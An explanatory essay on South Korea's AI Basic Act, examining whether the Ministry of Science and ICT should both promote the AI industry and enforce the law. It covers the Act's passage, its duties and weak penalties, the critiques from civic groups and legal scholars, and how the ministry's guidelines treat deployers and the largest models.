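# Should South Korea's science ministry both promote and regulate AI?

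## What does the AI Basic Act empower the science ministry to do?

South Korea's science ministry is responsible for both building up the country's AI industry and enforcing the main AI law on it.

The AI Basic Act's full title presents it as a framework for developing artificial intelligence and laying a foundation of trust in it. The National Assembly passed the law on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It is a horizontal law, which applies one set of AI rules across the economy, whereas Japan and the United Kingdom mostly leave AI to the existing regulators of each field. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), Article 1 aims both to protect human rights, dignity and quality of life and to strengthen national competitiveness. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is responsible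 for both aims.

### The ministry

The science ministry is a regulator as well as a funder of research. Between 2008 and 2017, a series of reorganisations joined the Ministry of Science and Technology, which made science policy, to the Ministry of Information and Communication, which regulated telecommunications carriers. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the legal scholar Park (2026) writes that AI went to the office of the second vice minister, which descends from the telecommunications side, and compares this to the US Federal Communications Commission taking charge of AI. The old communications ministry began as a postal agency and later stretched its telecommunications statute to cover internet service providers and then digital platforms.

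The ministry regulated telecommunications long before it had an AI law to enforce. Telecommunications rules protect a network's customers from its owner, and Park suspects that this background helps explain why the Act's duties are owed mostly to users of AI rather than to other people whom AI affects.

The minister also has more influence in the cabinet than before. In a November 2025 release, the ministry gave Bae Kyung-hoon's title as Vice Prime Minister and Minister of Science and ICT.

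### How the Act passed

The government first made a general AI law part of its policy in the National AI Strategy of December 2019. The ministry had one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), draft the text. Between 2020 and 2023, the ministry also convened four successive task forces of lawyers, scholars and other experts. Members of the Assembly then introduced the bills. Park notes that Korean ministries often work this way because lawmakers' bills don't have to go through the advance notice and regulatory impact assessment required for government bills.

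In February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly approved a merged version of the bills before it. The merged bill went no further and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024, after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission (NHRC) objected to a clause that would have permitted AI first and regulated it later.

Nineteen new bills followed in the next Assembly. A note by the law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), attributes five of them to the ruling party, twelve to the opposition and two to members of both. The Assembly's science committee passed a merged text on 26 November 2024 and the judiciary committee followed on 17 December, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the plenary vote on 26 December, 260 of the 264 members present voted in favour, one voted against and three abstained, according to 이's ZDNet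 Korea report, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026). The text was less settled than that margin suggests. Nine days earlier, the chair of the judiciary committee had urged members to pass the bill and fix its unfinished parts by amendment.

Park says the ministry combined promotion and regulation in one statute to win votes, because industry wanted support while civic groups and progressive lawmakers wanted safeguards. Officials implied to Park informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion and accepted regulation to get it. This account comes from one participant, who advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union's approach and later worked with the presidential AI committee. The law's proportions fit the account, since the promotion chapter had fourteen articles at passage and the duties on companies take up six.

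### Two sets of powers

The table follows the article list in the official English version, Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which includes the amendments of January 2026.

| Promotion | Regulation |
|---|---|
| Article 6: a master plan for AI every three years | Article 31: notice to users and labels on AI output |
| Articles 13–14: support for research and development; technical standards | Article 32: safety of the largest models |
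| Article 15: training data | Article 33: confirmation of whether a system is high-impact |
| Articles 16–20: adoption of AI, small companies, users' costs, start-ups, links with other industries, reform of rules | Article 34: duties of operators of high-impact AI |
| Articles 21–22-3: specialists, expansion abroad, research institutes | Article 35: impact assessment |
| Articles 23–25: clusters, demonstration facilities, data centres | Article 36: local representatives of foreign companies |
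| Article 26: an industry promotion association | Articles 40 and 43: investigations, corrective or suspension orders, fines |

The science ministry shares promotion with the rest of the government but enforces the Act almost alone. In the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a Vietnamese paraphrase of the original text, many of the promotion articles address "the Government" or the state and local authorities together. Others name the minister, who is responsible for the master plan, training data, the training of specialists and help for small companies. In the regulatory articles, the minister confirms a system's status, receives safety results, investigates and issues orders.

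Promotion and regulation appear together in the master plan. The current plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028 and carries the names of both the ministry and the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body for AI policy. It aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategic fields include computing infrastructure, talent, home-grown models, defence and "AI regulatory innovation".

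The most recent amendment enlarged the promotion side. The Assembly passed it on 30 December 2025; some parts took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026 and others on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) goes through the main additions:

- State bodies must give AI products and services priority consideration when they buy (Article 16).
- National and local government may pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them (Article 17-2).
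- Ministries may draw on a state venture-capital fund for AI start-ups (Article 18).
- Universities and companies may set up AI research institutes with the science minister's permission (Article 22-2).

The amendment also requires policymakers to consider groups with poor access to AI. None of the changes Shin & Kim describe adds to the ministry's powers to investigate or punish.

### Which duties bind

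The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators", its single category for those who develop AI or provide products and services that use it. Users, who receive those products and services, have no duties, and neither does a private person who makes a deepfake with someone else's tool. The Act bans no uses of AI outright, and it exempts systems used only for national defence or security.

Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and to mark the output of generative AI as such. Where sound, images or video could be mistaken for real, users must be able to clearly recognise the notice.

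The Act also requires safety measures for the largest models, but few systems meet the conditions. The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree that the ministry drafted to fill in the Act's details, sets the main threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations in training. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. In early 2026 Park found no Korean model above the threshold, so for now this duty concerns a handful of American companies.

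Most of the Act's difficult cases involve high-impact AI. The term covers systems that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in one of ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, judgments about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions on public services, and the assessment of students. A presidential decree can add other areas. Under Article 33, the operator must determine in advance whether its system qualifies. Asking the ministry to confirm the answer is optional.

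If the system qualifies, Article 34 requires plans for managing risks, explaining results as far as is technically feasible, and protecting users, as well as human oversight and records of these measures. The minister must publish the detailed content of each measure but "may recommend" that operators follow it. A hospital-software company, for example, must have a risk management plan, but the ministry's description of a good plan is only advice.

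The provision on impact assessments is weaker still, since under Article 35 an operator "shall endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effects on basic rights before offering it. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* treats this as voluntary but notes an incentive to comply, because state bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. Safety certification under Article 30 is also voluntary and earns a similar preference. The minister can also support small companies that carry out assessments or the measures for high-impact AI. This part of the Act uses public purchasing and subsidies where an order might be used elsewhere, and a ministry that both promotes and regulates AI can use them together.

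The weakness of Article 35 matters because, according to Park, impact assessment is the only one of the operators' duties that protects affected persons. It is also the only one that operators need merely make an effort to fulfil. The Act defines an affected person as someone whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product seriously affects, whether or not that person uses it. One example is a job applicant whom an employer screens with AI. The notices and labels of Article 31 and the protection plans of Article 34 are for users. Under Article 3, affected persons should receive a clear and meaningful explanation of how a system reached its result, within technical and reasonable limits, but the Act sets no fine for violating this principle.

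A foreign company with no address in South Korea must also appoint a local representative if it exceeds any one of several thresholds. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists these as 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of more than one million Korean users a day. A past fine for defying a corrective order also triggers this requirement.

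An operator that fails to give advance notice, or a foreign operator that fails to appoint its representative, can be fined immediately. For missing labels, neglect of large-model safety or neglect of the Article 34 duties, the ministry investigates first. It may open an investigation when it finds or suspects a breach, or when it receives a report or complaint. Its officials can inspect premises and demand records. If they confirm the breach, the minister can order the operator to correct it or to stop, and only an operator that disobeys the order can be fined. The maximum fine in every case is 30 million won (about US$20,000).

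A lender that scores applicants with high-impact AI and has no human oversight risks only an order to correct that failure under the Act, not a fine. Obeying a suspension order would hurt a company much more than the fine would, but the Act's fine for defying one is the same 30 million won. Large companies will mostly comply to protect their reputation and their relations with the government, not to avoid the fine.

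Shin & Kim do not list Articles 33 and 35 among the duties open to investigation. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact can still be in breach of Article 34, but the ministry has to notice the breach. The Act's regulatory side typically depends on the ministry in this way. The minister publishes the guidance on what counts as high-impact, answers companies that ask, and decides whether a suspicion or complaint deserves an investigation. The ministry has announced that it will hold back most investigations and fines for at least a year. This discretion leaves plenty of room for the ministry's promotional role to affect enforcement, whether or not it does.

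### What other bodies can do

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which is the data protection authority, and the NHRC have no article of their own in the Act. The PIPC can act against AI services under privacy law, and the ministry consulted it on the draft Enforcement Decree. The NHRC can recommend that the ministry or the Assembly make changes, as it did in 2023 and twice in 2025, but it cannot issue orders.

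Other ministries have a say in the master plan and keep the laws of their own fields. Article 5 covers the Act's relationship to other statutes, and Article 34 counts equivalent measures as compliance. For digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships, the Enforcement Decree exempts an operator that follows the relevant sector's law from some or all of the Article 34 duties. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* concludes that the country has no single primary supervisory authority for AI, but names the science minister as responsible for enforcing the Act. These statements are compatible because several regulators can apply their own laws to an AI product, while only one ministry enforces this Act.

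The AI Safety Institute has expertise but no powers of compulsion. Article 12 allows the science minister to establish it and the government to fund it. The institute analyses risks, develops evaluation methods, studies policy and standards, and cooperates with counterparts abroad. According to DLA Piper, the minister operates it, and Park counts it among the ministry's subordinate agencies, so it offers no outside check on the ministry. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) recommends that the Assembly amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate systems already in use.

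The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, the only body in the Act with standing to overrule the ministry. A September 2025 decree, summarised in Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), enlarged the committee from 45 members to 50 and added the ministers for defence, health, the environment, labour and small business. The decree also gave the committee power to coordinate AI policy between ministries and to check that they carry it out. Under the Act, the committee decides on the master plan and on policy for high-impact AI, and it can add to the measures that Article 34 requires. It also promotes the industry, so it is not independent oversight in the usual sense. One of its functions under the Act is to identify and improve regulations that hold the industry back.

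In item 34 of its action plan, the committee told the ministry to prepare amendments to the Act and the rules under it. In March 2026 the ministry set up a research group of about fifty people, with separate divisions for academics, industry and civil society. A smaller working group began turning the proposals into draft articles in September, and the ministry reportedly planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter. NIA, which drafted the original law, is running the work. Where the divisions disagree sharply, NIA is considering writing two or more versions of the same article.

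## Why do critics want promotion and regulation separated, and what is the reply?

Civic groups object to the science ministry holding both roles because they expect a ministry that promotes AI to regulate it too little. The legal scholar Sangchul Park also objects, but thinks the ministry's desire for authority produced a law that regulates too much.

### The conflict of interest

The civic groups' argument runs roughly as follows:

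1. The science ministry's success depends mainly on the growth of the AI industry.
2. Enforcing the Act imposes costs on that industry.
3. The Act leaves the ministry wide discretion over when to investigate and how much to demand.
4. The ministry will therefore enforce the Act less than a body with no industry to promote.

Four organisations have made most of this case: People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a watchdog group; Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers; the Digital Justice Network, formerly Jinbonet; and the Institute for Digital Rights. They usually sign the same statements, and the institute began in 2015 with Jinbonet's support, so their views are closer to one shared opinion than to four independent ones.

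The critics argued in a joint opinion on the AI bills, submitted on 31 October 2024, that the authority that enforces the law, supervises compliance and provides remedies must be independent. They said every bill before the Assembly instead assumed that the science ministry would do this work. A committee under the president or prime minister, placed above the ministry, would not help, they argued, because the ministry would still do the practical work. In their view, the ministry had leaned towards promotion and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights. They also doubted that promotion needed a new law, because an older statute already authorised support for new technology and the ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025.

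The Ministry of Science and ICT hardly disputes that it leans towards promotion. In a 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, officials said they had "focused on promoting rather than regulating". The minister called the decree a cornerstone of the country's position among the top three AI powers.

The ministry has a concrete conflict because it funds Korean companies that build national foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. The action plan of the 국가인공지능전략위원회 and the ministry lists securing AI models as its fourth strategic field and regulatory reform as its fifth. A company that turns a subsidised model into a chatbot must label the output, and if it doesn't, the ministry decides whether to investigate. A public finding against that company would also reflect badly on the ministry's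 choice of whom to fund.

The threshold for the large-model safety duty raises a similar problem, because the duty applied to none of the Korean models that the ministry was supporting when the Act took effect. Officials justify the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by citing foreign practice. California uses the same figure, but the European Union uses 10<sup>25</sup>. The choice is defensible and doesn't prove favouritism, but a regulator that funded no models could have made it without raising that suspicion.

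One reply is that the Assembly chose light regulation when it passed the Act. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the Act as mixing European rights protection with American industrial promotion, with somewhat more weight on promotion. An independent regulator would inherit the same low fines and weak provision on impact assessments. This reply is strong on the text of the Act, even though the ministry did much to shape that text. It is much weaker on matters the Act leaves to the enforcer, such as which complaints to investigate.

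The argument also leaves out the risk to the ministry of doing nothing. Park notes that the Korean public and media tend to condemn the government after a prominent accident if it had passed no punitive law beforehand. A ministry that had ignored warnings about a dangerous medical device would probably face similar criticism. This pressure is weaker when harms are hard to see. Applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool, for example, may never learn that AI was involved, and so would have no reason to blame the ministry.

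The government also replies that AI adoption is at an early stage, so the country should build competitive companies first and add rules gradually. Byoung-il Oh, Jinbonet's president, answers in an article for APC, an international network of digital rights groups, that recruitment AI is already common in public institutions and businesses. The police have also reportedly tested cameras meant to identify and track people and predict crimes. These examples show that waiting has drawbacks, but they support earlier and stronger duties regardless of who enforces them.

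### "Allow first, regulate later"

The critics' best evidence about the ministry's priorities is a clause declaring the principle "allow first, regulate later", which never became law. The National AI Strategy of 2019 had already adopted the principle as a basic direction, and Park says the ministry's early efforts concentrated on keeping the declaration in the bill. The clause helped delay the 2023 bill. Civic groups demanded in March that the science committee re-examine the whole text, and the NHRC objected in August.

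The ministry gave way on the clause but on little else, according to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. The report says the ministry told the public that it had revised the bill to reflect civic groups' opinions, while telling companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" them. This account comes from the ministry's opponents, but the later bills support part of it. The ruling party's main bill of 2024, which the report treats as the government's own, omitted the clause and otherwise closely resembled the old text.

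Two other members' bills revived the clause in 2024, and the joint opinion objected to both. The Assembly left the clause out of the merged Act.

The episode supports the claim that the ministry preferred promotion. It also shows that outside pressure could shift the ministry's position without a change of regulator. But that pressure concerned a bill, so opponents could read each draft and lobby legislators. Decisions not to investigate a company are much harder to see and contest.

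The Assembly may also be a weak check once a law is in force. The committee that oversees the ministry also handles broadcasting, one of the most partisan subjects in Korean politics. Park reports that eleven of the committee's twenty members were former journalists and only three had a background in science or technology.

### A different regulator or stronger duties?

Many of the critics' statements do not ask for a different regulator. The four organisations did ask for an independent authority in October 2024, repeating a point from their opinion that July, but after the Act passed, their demands mostly concerned its content. Chang and colleagues list seven main defects in the Act, including the absence of banned uses, weak penalties, missing remedies and the exemption for defence and security. The ministry's role as enforcer is not one of the seven, and Chang and colleagues count its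 new power to investigate and issue corrective orders as an improvement.

The 2025 statements follow the same pattern. MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025) reports that in April civic groups asked the ministry to widen the scope of high-impact AI, add safeguards and include their nominees in drafting the rules. In June, five organisations, including PSPD, Minbyun and Jinbonet, proposed measures on safety, unemployment, personal data, compensation for harm and military AI. The summary of MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) mentions no proposal for a new regulator.

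The NHRC has been more consistent still. It issued three opinions on the Act:

- **August 2023:** It asked the Assembly to delete "allow first, regulate later" and to add protections against rights violations and discrimination, including human rights impact assessments.
- **September 2025:** It urged "careful consideration" of a proposal to suspend some of the duties on companies, as MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports.
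- **December 2025:** It asked the ministry to strengthen the draft Enforcement Decree, with eight changes.

As reported, none of these opinions asked for another body to replace the ministry. *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025), a statement by fifteen organisations including KPTU and the Digital Justice Network, sets out the NHRC's eight points of December. The NHRC wanted a safety threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, protection for affected persons such as job applicants and patients, and records kept for ten years instead of five. It wanted the ministry to drop exceptions that let officials decline to investigate. It also asked for human rights experts to sit on the National AI Strategy Committee and to take part in the work on impact assessments and guidelines, and for the committee to deliberate on which defence and security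 systems should be exempt from the Act. These changes would involve more people in overseeing the ministry and give it more to enforce.

The fifteen organisations endorsed the list but doubted that the ministry would take it seriously. They pointed out that the ministry held an explanatory session two days after the comment period closed, and inferred that the session was mainly for industry. They conceded that the discussions were not public, so their inference is only a suspicion.

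By 2026 the Institute for Digital Rights was asking for other bodies to share the work. Its director, Chang Yeo-kyung, said in an interview in Kim (2026), *The Rights of the "Affected person"*, that a ministry whose main business is promoting advanced industry will naturally favour promotion. She called for separate laws on AI in fields such as health and labour, so that the ministries in those fields could act. She also wanted the NHRC to take part in human rights impact assessments, and said the ministry keeps the budget and staff for that work to itself and its agencies.

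Chang supported this demand by saying that the ministry's draft rules covered rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination but neglected social rights such as health and labour, which fall outside the ministry's field. The Ministry of Science and ICT release weakens her example because it lists the rights to health and education among those an assessment might cover, though its examples don't include labour rights. Even so, officials who work on technology may overlook rights that other parts of government handle every day.

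In a later interview, Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights*, Chang extended the criticism to the National AI Strategy Committee, which she said the ministry runs almost entirely. Her example was a proposal in the action plan to put AI care robots in older people's homes. She thought the planners treated it mainly as support for the robotics industry because the health ministry had little influence. The health minister already has a seat on the committee, so adding members would not by itself fix the lack of influence Chang described.

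### Did the ministry regulate to gain territory?

Park starts from the ministry's ambitions and arrives at the opposite worry:

1. Ministries compete for authority over new technologies.
2. A horizontal law gives one ministry authority over AI in every industry.
3. Joining promotion to regulation wins votes from people who would reject either one alone.
4. The science ministry therefore had reasons to want a broad law that did both, whether or not AI needed one.

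Park calls the choice of a horizontal law "bureaucratic rent-seeking", meaning that an agency pursued power for its own sake, and he calls the bargain over votes "logrolling". He argues that the result is duplicated and badly fitted rules. A single set of duties can impose fairness standards on systems whose main danger is physical, or safety requirements on systems that mainly affect rights, and both can clash with existing laws in those fields.

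The premise about competing agencies has some independent support. *인공지능기본법의 제정에 따른 개인정보보호법과의 관계에 대한 공법적 고찰*, a public-law study of how the Act relates to privacy law, describes disputes over jurisdiction between the authorities for AI and for personal data.

Park took part in the debate over reform. Besides advising the ministry in 2021, he chaired a subcommittee of the Korean Association for AI and Law. By his account, the subcommittee's draft became the prototype for item 34 of the action plan, which orders amendments to the Act. He therefore has a stake in the view that the Act needs repair. The ministry also funded the research grants behind his article, which if anything gave him a reason to soften his criticism of it.

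The weak point is the inference about the ministry's motive. Park's own history includes other explanations for a broad law. Civic groups wanted a European-style framework, members of the Assembly wanted credit for an early AI law, and the ministry feared blame if an accident came first. Any of these could have led to a horizontal law even if the ministry had not wanted more jurisdiction. The ministry also later agreed to treat compliance with some other ministries' laws as compliance with its own, which would be odd if it were trying to accumulate power. Park would answer that it agreed only after opinion at home and abroad had turned against heavy regulation. The jurisdictional motive is plausible, but nobody has shown that it was the deciding reason for the broad law.

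The two arguments differ because they concern different stages of a law. During drafting, a ministry gains authority from a broad law and has little to lose. Once the law is in force, each investigation upsets companies that the ministry wants to see grow. A ministry could therefore rationally want a broad law and then seldom enforce it.

A company that sells hiring software, for example, may have to meet all the duties for high-impact AI. If the ministry rarely investigates, Park and the civic groups would both be right, because the company would have paid to comply while a wrongly rejected applicant gained almost nothing.

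Favouritism and regulatory overreach would still need different remedies. An independent regulator would remove the temptation to spare a favoured industry, but it would have its own reasons to expand its authority. It might regulate even more widely, since it would have no growth target to restrain it. Park proposes fitting the rules to each context and puts less weight on who enforces them.

### Objections in the Assembly

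Assembly members and witnesses raised many objections, but few concerned the ministry's independence. In the judiciary committee on 17 December 2024, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party challenged the ministry's power to investigate. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that he objected because the power appeared only in the merged bill, not in the original texts. His objection was procedural, and he did not argue that a promoter of AI should not investigate AI companies.

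Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party criticised the Act's exemption for defence and national security. He asked whether it could cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations, which he said had happened during the martial-law crisis earlier that month. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that later legislation could deal with defence. Kim's worry about unchecked state power is serious, but changing the civilian regulator would not address it, because the exempt systems fall outside the Act.

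An exchange about copyright at the same meeting was more relevant to independence. The copyright director of the culture ministry, which spoke for authors and artists, asked for a duty to disclose lists of the data used to train generative AI. Yoo answered that the head of the government had settled the matter that morning and that the director had apparently bypassed the proper hierarchy. The government had therefore ruled out a stronger duty before the committee could consider it. An independent regulator could have given its view in public, although the Assembly would still have had to write the duty into law.

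Industry objected to the burdens of regulation. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reports that Bae Kyung-hoon of LG AI Research recommended a minimal set of standards at a hearing in September 2024. Bae later became the science minister. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* reports that Choi Kyung-jin, president of an association of AI lawyers, wanted special exceptions to speed up innovation, while other experts stressed regulation.

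After the Act passed, the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper on "promotion laws that block industry", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. At a hearing the following February, industry representatives complained about watermarks, the definition of high-impact AI and the ministry's investigative power. The main demand in The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* was a grace period of two to three years. The same newspaper's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reports that 65 experts then formed a group to study narrower duties and milder sanctions. Companies that dislike the investigative power would presumably also dislike it, perhaps more, if an independent agency held it.

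Some members have since moved in the opposite direction. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* (2026) records a bill of 20 July 2026 that would add human rights protections and standards against discrimination. Its stated subject is again what companies must do.

### The case for one ministry

The first argument for keeping both tasks in the ministry is that officials who fund models, data centres and research have reason to know what the technology can do and how it is developing. A new regulator would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists or depend on the ministry's advice. Chang concedes that the ministry handles security threats and technical safety well. Her criticism concerns human rights, where its technical skill is less useful. The ministry's expertise is therefore a much stronger reason to let it test large models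 than to let it judge whether a hiring tool is fair.

Coordination is another advantage. While drafting the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT consulted the authorities for food and drugs, finance, nuclear safety, trade and personal data to reduce duplicate rules. A cabinet minister can settle overlaps faster than an agency outside the cabinet. But quick coordination can also leave out people who disagree. In the Heinrich Böll Stiftung interview, Chang gives the example of a special law on data centres that passed after discussion only in the Assembly's science committee, not in the committees responsible for the environment.

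Keeping both roles in one ministry appeals to companies because it offers speed and a single point of contact. The ministry planned to confirm within 30 days whether a system is high-impact, with one possible 30-day extension. It also promised a support centre to answer questions, along with expert advice and money towards certification and impact assessments. A start-up could learn what the law requires and get help paying to comply in one place. This convenience does not require the ministry to keep the power to punish, because the support centre could stay where it is while another body investigated.

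The ministry's broader defence is its principle of "minimum necessary regulation", which the government presents as a way to protect the public without stifling a young industry. If the Assembly wants light rules, an enforcer that understands their cost to business may apply them more sensibly than one that builds its reputation by imposing penalties. But the same ministry decides how much regulation is necessary, so its stated aim cannot reassure anyone who doubts its judgment.

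The US think tank ITIF offers the fullest praise for a unified approach, but it does not defend a single regulator. It argues that strategy, promotion and regulation depend on one another, and that central direction keeps money from being scattered across unconnected projects. The government's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026. ITIF approves of the national strategy and most of the industrial policy, but objects to the Act's broad definitions, mandatory labels, use of computing power as a measure of risk, and paperwork for high-impact AI. It warns that because one law contains everything, bad rules can undermine the good parts.

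ITIF also calls the National AI Strategy Committee a "master regulator" and objects to its power to press ministries to change their rules. It would let the committee keep control of strategy and spending but leave regulation to the ministries that know each field, such as health, finance and transport.

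## How has the ministry used its powers so far?

If the civic groups are right, the science ministry will do less to protect people than the Act allows. If Park is right, its rules will burden companies and achieve little. The ministry promised a workable balance. Ten months after the Act took effect, the ministry has postponed most enforcement, so the evidence is mostly the rules themselves. They require almost nothing of many organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, and they require some developers and resellers to do things they can hardly do.

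### How deployers became users

The most important change concerned deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work, such as hospitals, banks and employers. The ministry made this change mainly through a guideline on high-impact AI, which it published the day the Act took effect.

The Act recognises two kinds of AI business operator. One develops AI and provides it to others. The other provides products or services "by use of" AI that a developer has supplied. Many readers took the second kind to include deployers, because the EU's AI Act, the model for the Korean law, gives deployers duties.

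According to Park, the ministry reached a different result because its guideline emphasizes the word "provide". A company is an operator if it delivers an AI function for others to use, but not if it uses AI only internally or sells results it produced with AI.

Under the Act, a hospital that buys diagnostic software counts as a user because it receives an AI product, so the software company must inform and protect it. The ministry then gave developers and resellers duties that would suit a deployer, such as monitoring a system in daily use.

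The guideline also narrowed the definition of high-impact AI. The narrower definition covers fully automated hiring, for example, but largely leaves out systems that only advise the person making the decision. Officials said few systems besides highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify, and that the rules are aimed at future risks.

### A hospital, its software and a patient

Suppose a company develops software that diagnoses disease from scans, and a hospital buys it and uses it on a patient. According to Park, the final guideline treats a medical device as high-impact only if it belongs to the highest risk class, level 4. Health services count if medical staff cannot actively intervene in them. Software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check would probably fall outside both groups, in which case nobody would have duties under Article 34.

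If the software does qualify, the Act applies as follows:

| | Duties | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Tell the hospital that the product uses high-impact AI; manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records; try to assess effects on basic rights | None |
| **Hospital** | None | Notice, explanations and a user protection plan, including efforts to compensate it after an accident |
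| **Patient** | None | A general principle that affected persons should receive an explanation; consideration in the impact assessment, if the developer makes one |

Under the Enforcement Decree's exemption for digital medical products, the developer may not have to do everything in the first row. The exemption keeps companies from having to prove the same thing to two regulators, and it is one of the better examples of the balance the ministry promised.

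The patient keeps any rights under medical, privacy and liability law, but the AI Basic Act adds very little. The ministry's guideline recommends that developers consider affected persons when the user is someone else, but Park points out that this has no basis in the text of the Act. A patient who subscribes to a diagnostic app at home would be better protected, because that patient is a user.

The arrangement is awkward for developers too. A company that supplies a hospital can probably arrange by contract to monitor the software and collect feedback. But the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often doesn't know who is deploying it and so can't train their staff. Small resellers also have to protect large hospitals that have more bargaining power. Civic groups and Park can therefore both cite the same guideline to support their positions.

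A court might not accept the ministry's reading. The guidelines do not bind judges, and Park thinks the phrase "by use of" more naturally describes deployers than developers or resellers.

The meaning of "provide" was still unclear in November 2026. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports a seminar talk in which the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a lender that builds its own AI to screen applicants could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the system. Kang did not claim that this reading was correct, but wanted the law to rule it out. A hospital that built its own diagnostic system could make the same argument, and there would be no outside developer to take on the duties either.

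### Was this favouritism?

Errors in the Act partly explain the result. The Assembly wrote most of the duties to protect users and did not divide them among developers, resellers and deployers. The ministry could not rewrite those articles by decree, but it could have treated deployers as operators and chose not to.

The ministry excluded deployers while other governments were moving towards lighter rules. Canada's AI bill, from which South Korea took the term "high-impact", lapsed in January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months. Korean companies also feared that the Act would burden every industry at once, and excluding deployers was a quick way to address that fear without asking the Assembly to amend the Act.

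Trade pressure explains the treatment of deployers less well. In October 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group that represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked the government to divide responsibility clearly between developers and deployers, and to apply high-impact duties to complete systems instead of the models inside them. According to Park, the government considered American companies' views carefully because of the alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes. Yet the final guidelines gave developers some of the deployers' work, which a group representing developers is unlikely to have wanted.

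Moving hospitals' and employers' duties onto AI developers also complicates the charge of a conflict of interest, since a ministry that simply wanted to protect developers would not have done so. The choice makes more sense if the ministry wanted other industries to adopt AI, which it must also promote under the Act. The narrow definition of high-impact AI fits the charge better, because it spares both developers and deployers. But the ministry was also responding to complaints that its rules overlapped with those of other regulators.

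The Assembly has pushed back on the ministry's labelling rules. The ministry lets a chatbot or image generator meet the labelling duty with a logo or text on the screen while people use it. Once someone downloads or shares the output, it needs a visible or audible mark or one that only machines can read, though a machine-readable mark is not enough for deepfakes. The chair of the Assembly's science committee directed the ministry to require at least one visible or audible notice alongside any machine-readable mark, and the Decree now does.

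Park doubts that the stricter rule does much good, because people can crop a visible mark out of an image. Still, the episode shows that legislators can change the ministry's rules when they care about a detail.

### The threshold for the largest models

The safety duty in Article 32 covers only systems that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and pose broad and serious risks. This figure is the total for the whole of training, though some English accounts wrongly describe it as a number of operations per second.

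The first condition can be checked by calculation. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for example, is above the European Union's threshold but only halfway to South Korea's. A model must also meet the other two conditions, which require judgment, so a large training run alone does not bring it under the duty.

Park cites March 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both well over the threshold. Newer flagship models from the largest American companies have probably crossed it too, but developers seldom publish the figures. It is therefore uncertain which models meet all three conditions, though there are few candidates.

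Park calls the ministry's guideline for these models rigorous, but also broad and ambiguous. So the ministry was willing to write demanding rules that no Korean company had to follow at the time. This is consistent with favouring domestic companies. American trade pressure explains it less well, because it should have made these rules the weakest, although the high threshold keeps the number of affected companies small.

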